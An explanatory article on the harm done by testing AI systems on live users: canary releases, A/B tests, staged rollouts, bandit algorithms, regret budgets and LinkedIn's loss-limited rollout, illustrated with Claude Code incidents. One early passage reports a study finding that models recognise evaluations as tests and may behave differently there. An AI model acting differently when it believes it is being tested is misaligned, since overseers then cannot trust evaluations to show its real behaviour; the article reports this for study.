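# Harm caused by testing AI systems on live users and real systems

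## What a live test is and how its harm is counted

A live test is any test in which an AI system's outputs or actions reach real people or real outside systems. A company with a new version of a chatbot, recommendation engine or driving system usually checks it first on stored examples and in simulation. It then gives some users the new version (the candidate) while the rest keep the current one (the incumbent). Live tests find faults that the earlier checks miss, but those faults mostly affect people who did not decide to run the test.

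### Why companies test on real users

The practice comes from ordinary software. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter of guidance for engineers, justifies it by pointing out that a test environment never matches the live service exactly and that tests do not cover every situation. Machine-learning systems are even harder to test in advance because their behaviour depends on data as well as code. For *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production*, Shankar, Garcia and colleagues (2024) interviewed 18 machine-learning engineers at firms of all sizes. The engineers described releasing changes to a small fraction of users and then to larger ones, evaluating them at every step.

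The gap between offline tests and live use is even wider for chatbots, because people can type anything. In the OpenAI study *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) list three weaknesses of the usual pre-release evaluations: they cover too few kinds of use, they lean towards difficult or hostile prompts, and models can often recognize them as tests. When the researchers asked a model to sort transcripts into tests and real use, it labelled 98.9 to 100% of the transcripts from standard evaluations as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. A model that recognizes a test may behave differently in it, so a good offline score may not predict how the model behaves with real users.

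In March 2026 Anthropic released a change to Claude Code, its programming assistant, that was meant to clear old reasoning once from any session left idle for an hour. Because of a bug, the software kept clearing it at every later turn, which made the assistant forgetful and repetitive. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the change had passed human and automated code review, several layers of automated tests and use by the company's own staff.

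### Five forms, from least exposure to most

Shadow deployment comes first, though strictly it is not yet a live test. The new system receives real inputs and the software records what it would have done, but users see only the current system's answers. Engineers compare the two systems' records to decide whether to go further, and they have nothing to undo if they stop. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) places this step after simulation and before any real exposure. In the experiments in *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026), shadow deployment exposed problems that isolated tests had missed, with an average per run of 8 cases of unstable retrying and 17 of drift from policy.

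Shadow deployment cannot show how a person would have responded to the candidate's answer. It also works poorly for AI agents, systems that edit files or send requests, because an agent's second step depends on the result of its first. If engineers let the agent take the first step for real, the harm they hoped to predict can happen during the evaluation.

A canary release sends a small share of real traffic to the candidate for a limited time, so its answers reach people. The rest of the traffic serves as the comparison. If the candidate's error rate strays too far from the incumbent's, software can stop the release, send users back to the incumbent or call an engineer. Sending users back (rollback) can be as simple as changing a router setting, but it may take more for an AI system. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (Alenezi, 2026) treats behaviour as the joint product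 of code, data, feature definitions, model weights, prompts and the computing environment. Engineers need the old version of each to restore the old behaviour.

A staged rollout repeats the decision at increasing shares of traffic. Google recommends that the first stage rely on the most obvious signs of trouble, such as crashes and failed requests, and leave subtler measures to larger stages. At LinkedIn, engineers and product managers usually made each increase, according to Xu, Duan and Huang (2018). *SQR*, their paper, presents an algorithm to advise these staff, with a limit on tolerable loss that serves as a simple harm budget. The candidate can be rolled back at any stage, but with each stage more people have already encountered its faults.

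An A/B test compares the incumbent with the candidate by assigning users to them at random, so that a difference in outcomes comes from the version and not from who got it. The team that owns the product uses the result to decide which version to keep. The variance of the measured difference is proportional to 1/(q(1−q)), where q is the candidate's share of users, so the test is most precise when the share is one half. A 1% share gives a variance about 25 times as large as an even split of the same traffic. Xu and colleagues therefore advise teams to get to 50% as soon as the risk looks small and to stay there for at least a week. If the candidate is worse, ending the test returns its users to the incumbent but does not undo the harm they have already experienced.

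Online learning has no fixed candidate. The system updates itself repeatedly from the behaviour of its users, who meet each new version as it appears and supply the data for the next. Unless the operator adds a checkpoint, nobody decides whether to continue. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues, 2026) points out that the standard methods cannot detect and reverse an update that made the model worse. Its remedy is to put every retrained model through a two-stage canary. But a checkpoint holds back good updates as well as bad ones, and when retraining took very few resources, removing the canary improved overall results on 11 of the 13 data streams tested, counting both prediction errors and the resources used to intervene.

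### Counting the harm

The basic account multiplies four quantities:

**expected excess harm = traffic × share exposed × excess harm rate × time until rollback**

Suppose a chatbot handles one million conversations a day. A canary sends 1% of them, or 10,000 a day, to a candidate that does harm in an extra 0.1% of conversations, which makes 10 extra harms a day. If the company takes three days to roll it back, the test causes 30 extra harms. If the company had released the candidate to everyone and taken the same three days, there would have been 3,000.

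The company chooses the share and usually knows the traffic. The test is meant to measure the excess harm rate. The time until rollback depends on the detection delay, which is the time from the first harm to when someone recognizes it, plus the repair time. Three changes that made Claude Code worse in spring 2026 were reversed 34, 15 and 4 days after release, according to dates given by Anthropic. If rollback took 34 days, the 30 harms in the example would become 340.

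The harm from a live test depends on the share of users exposed multiplied by how long the test runs, so a small test can do more damage than a large one if it runs longer. Xu and colleagues describe a change that cuts revenue by 1%. Testing it on 10% of users for two weeks loses more money than testing it on 50% for two days, and only the second test is large enough to detect the loss.

The comparison of 30 with 3,000 also assumes, as Google openly does in its own version of the calculation, that detection and rollback take equally long at either share. Often they would not. Suppose the incumbent does harm in 1% of conversations and the candidate in 1.1%. A conventional statistical test, with a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of catching the difference, needs roughly 80,000 of the candidate's conversations, all correctly graded. The canary takes eight days to collect that many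 and causes about 80 extra harms. A full release collects them in two hours and also causes about 80, although it leaves no group on the incumbent for a fair comparison. When the delay depends only on sample size, then, a smaller share does not reduce the harm. It does reduce the harm when the delay comes from the time it takes users to notice and report a problem and staff to investigate it. The Claude Code delays were largely of this kind.

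Some harms are worse than others, so the full account multiplies each kind by a severity weight before adding them up. A clumsy answer might have a weight of 1 and a leaked medical record a weight of many thousands. Someone has to choose these weights, and simple models often leave them out. Google's model counts failed requests and, as acknowledged in a footnote, excludes incidents such as data leaks. Keeping the weighted total low can also conflict with learning which version is better, which statisticians call a conflict between regret and identification.

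### What a clean test proves

Many canaries end without a serious incident, but how strong this evidence of safety is depends on the number of trials. If each conversation carries a probability p of harm, the chance of n harmless conversations in a row is (1−p)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) explained the rule to surgeons who were reporting complication rates of zero. If no event occurs in n cases, and n is above 30, the true rate could still be as high as 3/n at 95% confidence.

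Suppose the canary above runs for one day, or 10,000 conversations, without harm. The true rate of harm could still be as high as 3 in 10,000 conversations, which is 300 harms a day at full traffic. To lower that upper limit to one harm a day, the company would need three million conversations without harm, which would take a 1% canary 300 days to collect.

The ceiling is an upper limit rather than an estimate, and the true rate may be zero. In drug safety, where the rule is routine, *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that the rule can make an effect nobody has seen look more frequent than it is. The ceiling can also be too low, because the rule assumes that somebody would have noticed every harm and that the canary's users resemble everyone else. If reviewers catch only half of the harms, the 300 becomes 600. The same article applies the rule to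 subgroups, where the ceiling is higher because the samples are smaller. If 200 of the 10,000 conversations were in one language, the ceiling for its speakers is 1.5%.

### Which harms the total includes

The formula measures excess harm, which is harm beyond what the incumbent would have caused. In the example with rates of 1% and 1.1%, the candidate harms 110 people a day in the canary, but only 10 of those cases are excess. Excess harm is the right measure for choosing between two versions, but it leaves out the other 100 people harmed, and a candidate with no excess harm may still be too harmful to offer. Excess harm can also be negative. If the candidate were safer by 0.1 percentage points, keeping it at a 1% share out of caution would allow 990 avoidable harms a day among the users still on the incumbent.

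Relative measures can miss increases in harm. Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, considers systems that update repeatedly, with each update compared to the latest version. Ten updates that each add 0.1 percentage points of harm would double a rate of 1%, yet each might pass its own test. Lonkar proposes comparing the most important abilities with a fixed reference version. Google recommends absolute standards for another reason, which is that a faulty canary can disturb the system it shares with the incumbent and make both worse, so the comparison shows no difference.

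An average can also hide harm to some users. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) examined language-model updates on six benchmarks and found that an update can raise average accuracy and still fail on questions the old model answered correctly. No single signal predicted which questions these would be. If a live test measures only the net change, such an update would appear harmless even if it harmed users who depended on the answers that were lost.

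A live test can also harm people who never used the system, such as someone a chatbot falsely accuses, a pedestrian hit by a self-driving car, or the owner of a server that an agent alters. These people did not choose the product, have no feedback button to report harm, and are not included in the traffic figures. Because one conversation may harm several of them, the harm rate has to count people harmed per conversation rather than the fraction of conversations that went wrong.

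Rollback stops new harm but does not undo harm already done. As Lonkar notes, it restores a configuration but cannot reverse an irreversible action in the outside world. A wrong answer does little harm if the user spots it within a minute, so quick detection prevents most of the harm from faults of this kind. When a fault is irreversible, such as publishing a secret, the first occurrence may cause all the harm. The company can then limit the harm only beforehand, by giving the candidate fewer permissions, improving checks and exposing fewer people.

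### Why a model is harder to watch than a server

Counting harm assumes that someone can tell a harmful output from a good one. This is easy when a web server fails, because each failed request returns an error code. In Google's worked example, the new version receives 5% of traffic and fails on 20% of those requests. The overall error rate rises to only 1%, which is easy to miss, but the fault is obvious on a chart that shows the two versions separately.

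Language models seldom give a signal this clear, because the same input can produce different outputs and correctness is often statistical, as Zhou (2026) explains in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*. A new model or prompt makes some answers better and others worse, so Burns (2025), in *Safe Evaluation and Rollout of AI Models*, a talk on Microsoft's Azure Copilot assistant, argues for judging regressions in aggregate, over many users' experiences. Small regressions require many cases to detect. The method in *Pay Only for Disagreement* (2026) caught 651 of 660 deliberately inserted regressions of two percentage points or more within 5,000 cases. The excess in the worked example is a twentieth of that size, and would take roughly 400 times as many cases to detect, since the number needed grows roughly with the square of the reduction. The results may also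 come late, because any measure of accuracy lags behind the live system by as long as the correct answers take to arrive, as Sadeghian and colleagues show.

Normal variation in performance can mask large faults. In August and September 2025, three infrastructure bugs degraded Anthropic's Claude models, and one of them affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reported that the problems looked like normal variation at first. Anthropic's evaluations missed what users were complaining about, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, according to the company's account as quoted by Willison (2025).

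One of the three Claude Code changes the following spring was an instruction to keep answers short. Weeks of internal testing had found no problems with it. After users complained, Anthropic ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop, and withdrew the instruction four days after release.

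## Minimizing loss during a test or finding the better version

A company testing a new chatbot wants to find out quickly and reliably which version is worse, but it also wants few users to get that version. Moving users away from the version that looks worse protects them but slows the collection of evidence about it. Statisticians study this conflict through the multi-armed bandit problem, which takes its name from a gambler choosing among slot machines ("one-armed bandits") with unknown payouts.

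### How to score a test

In a bandit problem, an algorithm chooses one of several options at each trial and observes a random reward from that option, but not the rewards the others would have given. William Thompson introduced the problem in 1933 with medical trials in mind. In a live test, the options are versions of the system, and each trial is a user or a conversation. The reward might be 1 if the conversation does no harm and 0 if it does.

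Let μ* be the average reward of the best option and μ(t) the average reward of the option chosen at trial t. Cumulative regret over T trials is the sum of the shortfalls:

**cumulative regret = (μ* − μ(1)) + (μ* − μ(2)) + … + (μ* − μ(T))**

If one version harms 0.1% of users and another 0.2%, each user on the worse version adds 0.001 to the regret, so a thousand such users add one extra harm on average. Regret is close to the excess harm in the basic account, but it is measured against the best version rather than the incumbent. A company that keeps users on an inferior incumbent therefore also accumulates regret.

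Simple regret measures only the gap between the best option and the one the algorithm recommends when the test ends. *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits* (Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz, 2008) gives examples of when each measure fits. In a trial of treatments for a severe disease, the patients in the trial are the people who need curing, so cumulative regret matters. A cosmetics firm tests its creams before it sells any, so only the quality of the cream it finally sells matters. Live tests of AI systems resemble both cases, because the users in a canary are customers with real problems, like the patients, and the winning version goes to far more people than took part in the test.

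The goal of identification is to name the best option correctly. Kaufmann, Cappé and Garivier (2014) analyse its two usual forms in *On the Complexity of Best-Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandit Models*. With fixed confidence, the experimenter sets a tolerable error probability δ, and the algorithm must name the best option with probability at least 1−δ in as few trials as possible. With a fixed budget, the experimenter sets the number of trials, and the algorithm must make the chance of a wrong answer as small as possible. An A/B test that runs until the evidence is strong enough is a fixed-confidence test, while one that runs for exactly two weeks is roughly a fixed-budget test.

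### Thompson sampling

Thompson's own algorithm is still in wide use. Google Analytics and the clothing service Stitch Fix have both run experiments with it, as Qin and Russo (2024) note in *Optimizing Adaptive Experiments*. When outcomes follow a normal distribution with a known standard deviation σ, it works as follows:

1. For each version, take the average outcome so far and its standard error, which is σ/√n after n users. These two numbers define a bell curve of plausible values for the version's true average.
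2. Draw one value at random from each curve.
3. Give the next user the version with the higher draw.
4. Record the outcome, update that version's curve and repeat.

Suppose σ is 1 and, after 100 users on each version, the incumbent averages 0.5 and the candidate 0.4. Both standard errors are 0.1. The candidate's draw will be higher 24% of the time, so it gets about a quarter of the next users. If the averages were still 0.5 and 0.4 after 1,000 users on each version, the candidate would get about 1%.

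Thompson sampling sends a smaller share of users to the candidate version as evidence against it grows, without a preset schedule. But a version that gets 1% of users produces little new evidence, so the method is slow to reach a firm conclusion.

### The least possible regret and the shortest possible test

In 1985 Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins proved a limit that no reasonable algorithm can beat. "Reasonable" here means that the algorithm's regret grows more slowly than any power of T, whichever option is best. This condition rules out algorithms that always choose the same option and are sometimes lucky. As Kaufmann and colleagues restate the limit, for large T:

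**cumulative regret ≥ log T × the sum, over all worse options, of (gap to the best option) / (KL divergence from the best option)**

The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence measures how much evidence one trial of a worse option gives, on average, that it is not the best. The number of trials an algorithm needs before it can safely rule out the option is about log T divided by this divergence, and each trial adds the gap to the total loss.

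For two options whose outcomes are normally distributed with variance σ² and whose means differ by Δ, the divergence is Δ²/(2σ²), and the least possible regret over T users is about (2σ²/Δ) log T. This minimum grows slowly with the number of users, rising by only half when a million users become a billion.

Kaufmann and colleagues proved the corresponding limit for identifying the better version. In the same two-option case, doing so with a small error probability δ takes about (8σ²/Δ²) log(1/δ) trials, and dividing users equally achieves this. Half of the trials use the worse version, so the test's regret is (4σ²/Δ) log(1/δ). With more than two options, an equal division is generally no longer best. Garivier and Kaufmann (2016) derived the ideal proportions in *Optimal Best Arm Identification with Fixed Confidence*.

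The two limits can be compared if the company tests first and then gives everyone else the winner. A wrong choice could lose up to TΔ, so the company sets δ, the chance of a wrong choice, at 1/T, which keeps the expected loss from a mistake below Δ. The loss during the test is then (4σ²/Δ) log T, twice the minimum. With σ = 1, Δ = 0.1 and a million users, the best adaptive algorithm gives the worse version to about 2,800 users. The test needs about 11,000 users and gives the worse version to half of them, about 5,500.

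Garivier, Kaufmann and Lattimore (2016), in *On Explore-Then-Commit Strategies*, proved that this factor of two is unavoidable for any strategy that divides users equally during the test and then commits. An equal division leaves the company equally uncertain about both versions. An adaptive algorithm soon collects so many observations of the better version that the company knows that version's average almost exactly. Only the worse version's average is then in doubt, so the test needs half as many trials of it as an equal division would.

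The factor of two holds when the number of users is very large. In simulations by Garivier and colleagues, testing and then committing did very well over short periods and fell behind only when TΔ² was much larger than 10 (with σ = 1). They also found that stopping early can matter more than whether the company tests and then commits or adapts throughout. If the company knows the size of the gap but not which version is better, a test that stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough has a quarter of the regret of the best fixed-length test, and adapting throughout has an eighth.

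### Why low regret slows the answer

Bubeck and colleagues proved that low cumulative regret during a test puts a floor under the simple regret at the end. Suppose an algorithm keeps its cumulative regret after n trials below a constant times some function ε(n), for every possible set of options with yes-or-no rewards. Then for any three or more such options, with averages that all differ and none of which is 1, there is an order of presenting them in which

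**expected simple regret ≥ (Δ/2) e^(−D·ε(n))**

where Δ is the gap between the best option and the next best, and D is a constant. The order matters only because an algorithm that favours, say, the first option on the list might be right by luck.

For the best regret-minimizing algorithms, ε(n) is log n, so the floor on simple regret is a power of n, such as 1/n. When trials are divided equally, simple regret falls exponentially. If an equally divided test has a 1% chance of a serious mistake, doubling its length lowers that chance to about 0.01%. Doubling the length of a low-regret test might only halve the chance of a serious mistake.

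The proof relies on the chance that the best option starts with a run of failures. An algorithm that avoids options that look bad will then rarely try it again, so the mistake can last. A good candidate with a bad first day could lose its traffic in this way. The theorem describes long tests, however. Bubeck and colleagues found that when tests are short or moderately long, low-regret algorithms can choose better than a method that divides trials evenly among the options.

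Yang, Tan and Jin (2024), in *Best Arm Identification with Minimal Regret*, studied how to minimize regret, the total loss from using worse options, in a test that must identify the best option with error probability at most δ. With two options and normally distributed outcomes, the minimum regret for small δ is about (2σ²/Δ) log(1/δ), where σ² is the variance of the outcomes and Δ is the difference between the two means. This is half the regret of dividing trials evenly. But any algorithm that achieves this minimum needs a test whose length grows faster than log(1/δ), while the length of the shortest possible test grows in proportion to log(1/δ). The extra trials use the better option, so they lengthen the test without adding regret.

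### What it costs to detect a small increase in harm

For a conventional test with two equal groups, the number of users needed in each group is

**n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1−p₁) + p₂(1−p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²**

where p₁ and p₂ are the two harm rates. The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the chance of detecting a real difference at 80%.

Suppose the current version harms 0.1% of users and the new version harms 0.2%. The test needs about 23,500 users in each group, and the new version harms about 24 more users than the current version would have. If the new version instead harms 0.11%, the test needs about 1.64 million users in each group, and the new version harms 164 more users.

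A fault that is ten times smaller does about seven times as much harm before the test detects it. The number of users needed to detect a fault grows with the inverse square of the gap, while the harm per user falls only in proportion to the gap, which is why Δ is in the denominator of both regret formulas. The factor is seven rather than ten because outcomes also vary less when harm is rarer. Severe faults do damage quickly, but a test can catch them after only a few cases, whereas most of the harm from slight faults comes from the length of the test.

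### What a small canary saves

A smaller canary reduces harm per day much more than it reduces harm per unit of evidence. If the candidate gets a share f of N daily users, it causes N·f·Δ extra harms a day. Because the variance of an A/B test depends on the split, each day's evidence is proportional to N·f·(1−f). The harm for a given amount of evidence is therefore proportional to 1/(1−f), which hardly changes once f is small. The table compares different shares with an even split, assuming outcomes vary equally on both versions.

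| Candidate's share | Harm per day | Length of test | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 25% | 0.50 | 1.3 | 0.67 |
| 10% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 0.56 |
| 1% | 0.02 | 25 | 0.51 |

Lowering the new version's share from 50% to 1% cuts the daily harm by 98% but the total harm by only about half. The theory gives the same factor of two, because in both cases the incumbent's harm rate becomes almost exactly known. A 10% share achieves most of the reduction in total harm, with a test about a ninth as long as at 1%.

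If a service has a million users a day, and the current version harms 0.1% of them while the new one harms 0.11%, a test that splits users evenly would take 3.3 days to detect the difference and cause 164 extra harms. A canary test that gives the new version to only 1% of users would cause 87 extra harms but take 87 days, and many AI models would have a successor before it finished.

A small canary prevents much more harm when the delay comes from people, as it did with Claude Code. If the candidate's rate is 0.2% and staff take an extra day to read the results and react, that day adds 500 extra harms at a 50% share and 10 at a 1% share.

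If the candidate is the safer version, a small canary exposes users left on the incumbent to avoidable harm for longer. With harm rates of 0.11% for the incumbent and 0.1% for the candidate, a 1% canary takes about 79 days and results in about 7,800 avoidable harms, compared with 164 under an even split. A canary keeps regret low only if the incumbent is the better version, which is what the company is running the test to find out.

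### Algorithms that pursue both aims

Some algorithms let the experimenter choose how much to favor low regret over a fast answer. *Bridging the gap between regret minimization and best arm identification* (Degenne, Nedelec and colleagues, 2019) starts from a standard algorithm called UCB (upper confidence bound). UCB gives each user the version with the highest optimistic estimate, which is the version's average result so far plus a margin for uncertainty. A version that few users have tried has a wide margin, so it still gets some traffic.

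Their variant, UCBα, multiplies the margin by a number α when it assigns users. It stops once one version's whole range of plausible values, calculated with the ordinary margin, lies above the other's. At α = 1 the algorithm is ordinary UCB and isn't guaranteed to finish within any given time. It divides users almost equally when α is very large.

Degenne and colleagues averaged 1,000 simulated tests of two versions whose true averages were one standard deviation apart. With α set to 1.5, UCBα had almost half the regret of testing and then committing, but the test took longer. With α at 4 or above, UCBα had more regret and also took longer, so the useful range of α is narrow.

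They also warn against heavy use of bandit algorithms in real A/B tests, because the algorithms can behave poorly when users' behaviour depends on when they arrive. If most weekday users get one version and most weekend users get the other, any difference in results may only reflect differences between the two groups. Keeping the split between versions fixed avoids this because both versions always have the same mix of users. Chatbots add another difficulty, since an algorithm can only react to harms that someone has already recognized.

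In Qin and Russo's model, the experimenter minimizes **c × (length of the test) + total regret**, where the regret covers everyone, including those who get the chosen version after the test. A small c leads to ordinary regret minimization, and a large c leads to the fastest possible identification of the better version.

Their algorithm modifies Thompson sampling. It repeats the random draws until two different versions have come out on top, first the leader and then a challenger. It gives the user the leader with probability β and the challenger otherwise. For very large populations, setting β at 0.5 guarantees that regret and test length are each at most twice their minimum. Setting it at 0.9 keeps regret within about 11% of the minimum and test length within ten times the minimum. In a simulation with six options and 100 million people, moderately reducing β greatly shortened the test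 and hardly changed the total regret.

With only two versions, β is the share of users who get the leading version. A value of 0.9 corresponds to the 10% row of the table, where the test takes 2.8 times as long as with an even split. Unlike a fixed 10% canary, the algorithm moves the 90% share to the candidate if the candidate takes the lead. This avoids most of the harm of holding back a safer version, but it also exposes most users to a candidate whose early lead may be luck. A company worried about rare, severe faults might therefore prefer the fixed canary.

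### How many people will use the winner

The right balance depends on how many people will use the chosen version after the test. With a million users a day and a gap of 0.01 percentage points, choosing the worse version causes 100 extra harms a day. After two days, that is 200 extra harms, more than the 164 harms of the evenly divided test, so a company that expects to keep the chosen version for months has a strong reason to make sure it has found the better one.

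The same test is impossible for a tool that only 20,000 patients will ever use, because it requires 3.3 million users. Qin and Russo say their theory is not appropriate when the population is small or the versions are nearly indistinguishable, because quickly choosing a possibly inferior version may then be better than running an expensive experiment.

*Balancing Performance and Costs in Best Arm Identification* (Harding and Kandasamy, 2025) makes this tradeoff precise by counting each trial as a loss c, expressed as a fraction of the penalty for a wrong choice. It finds that when the gap between two options is smaller than about √(σ²c), the trials needed to tell them apart lose more than the answer is worth, and an experimenter who knew the gap would do better to choose at random. With σ = 1 and c equal to one millionth, this threshold is 0.001.

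Some harms occur in every trial, whichever version the user gets, but extra harm arises only on the worse version. An evenly divided test gives half its users the worse version, which is also the average result of choosing one version for everyone by coin toss. So, measured by regret alone, the test is no worse on average than a guess. Its regret is high when the company already has good reason to think the candidate is more dangerous, and in that case the company should ask whether to test the candidate on people at all.

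### A budget for regret

The algorithms described so far keep the expected loss low, but none stops when the loss reaches a set limit. *SHPRR* (Nouli, Sentenac and Schiffer, 2026) adds such a limit, like the one in LinkedIn's staged-rollout algorithm. It compares many candidates with a baseline whose average reward is known from past use. After each trial, the algorithm adds the baseline's average minus the observed reward to a running total, which must never exceed a regret budget B. It also caps the number of trials, because candidates that beat the baseline reduce the running total and could otherwise keep the test going indefinitely.

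SHPRR stands for Sequential Halving with Proportional Regret Rationing. It works in phases:

1. Divide the regret budget among the phases in proportion to the number of candidates left in each, raised to a power α between 0 and 1. Divide the trials equally.
2. Try the remaining candidates in turn until the phase has used up its trials or its regret allowance.
3. Drop the half with the lowest averages so far.
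4. Carry any unspent allowance into the next phase, and continue until one candidate is left.

A test that starts with eight candidates has three phases, with eight, four and two candidates. If α is 0, each phase gets a third of the budget. If α is 1, the phases get 57%, 29% and 14%. Early trials cause the most loss because they still include the worst candidates, and dropping those early reduces the loss in later trials.

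Nouli and colleagues ran 500 simulations in each setting to compare SHPRR with three other algorithms. In a synthetic problem named Trap, SHPRR with α at 0.9 found the best option in 93% of runs, while the others found it in 53%, 46% and 3%. In OneSub, where one option stands out and all the others are equally bad, SHPRR succeeded about 90% of the time, compared with 99.8% for an algorithm called AT-LUCB. Rationing doesn't help there because every inferior option causes the same loss.

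They also used recorded votes on thousands of captions for *New Yorker* cartoons and advertising campaign data from the company Criteo. With α at 0.5, SHPRR found the best option in 53% of runs on one caption contest, and in 72% of runs on both a second contest and the Criteo data. On a third contest, an α of 0.9 worked better.

These experiments used simulated and recorded rewards, so no live users were at risk. The rationing also helps only when there are many candidates, such as dozens of possible prompts. With two candidates, there is only one phase, and it gets the whole budget whatever α is. The budget is still useful then, but it relies on the baseline's past average. If harm rises for everyone during the test, perhaps because of a news event, the candidates will use up the budget even if they are no more harmful than the baseline. Keeping some users on the baseline during the test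 would reveal this.

### When gains to some users offset harm to others

In SHPRR, good results refill the budget. Suppose a harmless conversation scores 1, a harmful one scores 0, and the baseline averages 0.999. Each harmful conversation uses 0.999 of the budget, and each harmless one restores 0.001. A candidate with the same harm rate as the baseline therefore uses none of the budget on average, however many people it harms. This is defensible because the baseline would have harmed just as many.

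Offsetting is harder to defend when the score mixes harms with other benefits. Suppose a solved problem scores 1, a neutral answer 0.5 and a harmful answer 0, with a baseline of 0.5. A candidate that solves the problem for 60% of users and harms the other 40% averages 0.6, so the budget grows on average with each conversation. The harmed users receive no compensation, and larger total gains for other people give someone whose medical record was leaked no reason to accept the trade.

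Nouli and colleagues also describe a stricter rule, which they use as a benchmark. It counts only the shortfalls (the "positive part" of the regret), so good results never refill the budget. They object that good candidates use up the budget as well as bad ones, and this is a strong objection. Suppose the incumbent harms 0.1% of users, the candidate harms 0.05%, and the company allows a total of 20 harms. Applied to these harms, the stricter rule would end the test after about 40,000 users, even though the incumbent would have harmed about 40 of them, twice as many as the candidate.

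A better rule would offset only harms of the same kind. If a candidate causes 20 privacy leaks, preventing 40 others would offset them, but saving a million people a minute each would not. A company could keep a separate budget for each serious kind of harm and refill it only when the candidate prevents harm of that kind. Separate budgets for different groups of users would also stop improvements for English speakers from offsetting failures in other languages. Each budget would then cover fewer cases, so it would take longer to give a clear signal.

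### When one trial can do irreversible damage

Bandit models add each loss to a total, and the next trial goes ahead as usual. SHPRR can stay within its budget because rewards lie between 0 and 1, so no trial can lose more than 1. Within each phase, it stops when less than 1 remains.

If one action can delete a company's database or kill a pedestrian, a budget sized for ordinary faults cannot stop the test in time. Rescaling the rewards does not solve this, because if a catastrophe counts as 1 and a clumsy answer as 0.0001, a budget of 1 still allows one catastrophe or ten thousand clumsy answers.

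Better allocation of users still leaves some of them with the worse version. The Lai–Robbins limit implies that any algorithm that performs well whichever version is better must use the worse one about (2σ²/Δ²) log T times in the two-option normal case. Rare catastrophes are also hard to rule out safely. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that a catastrophe happens less than once in 100,000 trials takes 300,000 trials without one. If the true rate were exactly one in 100,000, those trials would produce three catastrophes on average. If even one catastrophe is unacceptable, the evidence has to come from somewhere other than live trials.

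Hou, Zhong and Tan (2026), in *On the Benefits of Free Exploration for Regret Minimization in Multi-Armed Bandits*, model an algorithm that gets a number of free trials before regret starts to count. If the number of free trials is on the order of log T, the trials remove part of the later regret. If the number grows faster than log T, the later regret no longer has to grow with T. One example is a robot that tries out several control programs in a laboratory or simulator, where its mistakes don't affect customers.

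Hou and colleagues' other main example is a beta version released to a small group of users. They treat the loss from it as zero or negligible because it does not affect most users. But beta testers can lose files or follow dangerous advice, and a beta version with access to outside systems can permanently damage those systems. Leaving these harms out of the regret understates how much harm the test can do.

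## LinkedIn's staged rollout with a limit on losses

LinkedIn was running more than 5,000 experiments a year by 2018, according to Xu and colleagues, and a new feature usually went to a small share of users first. *Balancing Risk and Reward* (2023), by Li and Bojinov of Harvard and Mao of LinkedIn, presents an algorithm that sets this share at each stage of a rollout. The company first decides how much loss it can accept from the whole release. The algorithm then gives the feature to as many users as it can, up to half of them, while keeping the chance of exceeding that limit small.

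### The cost, the budget and the guarantee

Let Y(1) be the outcome a user would have with the candidate and Y(0) the outcome the same user would have with the incumbent. The outcome could be revenue or the number of visits. The cost of stage t is the treatment effect, added up over the treated users:

**r_t = the sum of Y(1) − Y(0) over everyone who gets the candidate in stage t**

The total over all T stages is R_T, and a negative total is a loss. The company sets a budget B, which is a negative number, and a risk tolerance δ. The algorithm has to ensure that

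**P(R_T > B) ≥ 1 − δ**

With B = −100 and δ = 5%, the release must have at least a 95% chance of losing less than 100 units. Li and colleagues call exceeding the budget "ruin".

Nobody can observe this loss directly, because each user gets only one version. The algorithm uses data from users who stayed on the existing version to estimate what users given the new version would have done on it, and it counts the uncertainty of that estimate as part of the risk.

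### How the algorithm sizes each group

The company can divide a total risk of ruin δ equally among T stages by allowing each stage a risk of 1 − (1−δ)^(1/T). With five stages and δ = 5%, this is 1.02% per stage, because a 98.98% chance of avoiding ruin at each stage gives a 95% chance of avoiding it across all five. The company can also hold back some of the budget or the risk for later stages, which helps if engineers expect to repair the candidate during the release.

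Each stage then works as follows:

1. Describe the true average of each version by a bell curve, whose width reflects how uncertain the company is.
2. For each possible group size, predict the range of total losses up to the end of the stage.
3. Choose the largest group, up to half of the stage's users, that keeps the chance of ruin within the stage's allowance. If no size does, give the candidate to nobody.
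4. Run the stage, update both curves with the outcomes and repeat.

Suppose that B is −100, and that before the release the company's best guess for both averages is 0, with a standard deviation of 0.1. Individual outcomes have a standard deviation of 1. If m users get the candidate in the first stage, the predicted total effect has a mean of 0 and a variance of

**2m + 0.02m²**

The first term comes from differences between individual users. The second comes from uncertainty about the two averages, and it grows with the square of m because a wrong guess about the candidate affects everyone who gets it. A 1.02% chance corresponds to 2.32 standard deviations below the mean, so the largest safe group satisfies 2.32 × √(2m + 0.02m²) = 100, which gives about 259 users. If the company knew much less about the versions, with a standard deviation of 1 for each average, the largest safe group would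 be 30 users.

The first stage's results determine how many users can get the candidate in the second. Suppose each stage has 1,000 users and the incumbent averages 0 in the first. If the candidate also averages 0, the formula allows it 371 users in the second stage. If it averages −0.1, it gets 136, and if it averages 0.1, it gets the maximum of 500. Good results add to the budget, so this algorithm, like SHPRR, lets gains for some users offset harm to others.

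### Simulated releases

For the conference version of *Balance Risk and Reward*, Li and colleagues simulated 5,000 releases under each of five conditions. Each release had ten stages of 500 users, a budget of −500 and a risk tolerance of 5%.

| Outcomes in the simulation | Releases that exceeded the budget |
|---|---|
| Normally distributed | 1.22% |
| Normally distributed, with each user's two possible outcomes correlated | 1.52% |
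| Only two possible values | 1.30% |
| Occasional extreme values | 1.24% |
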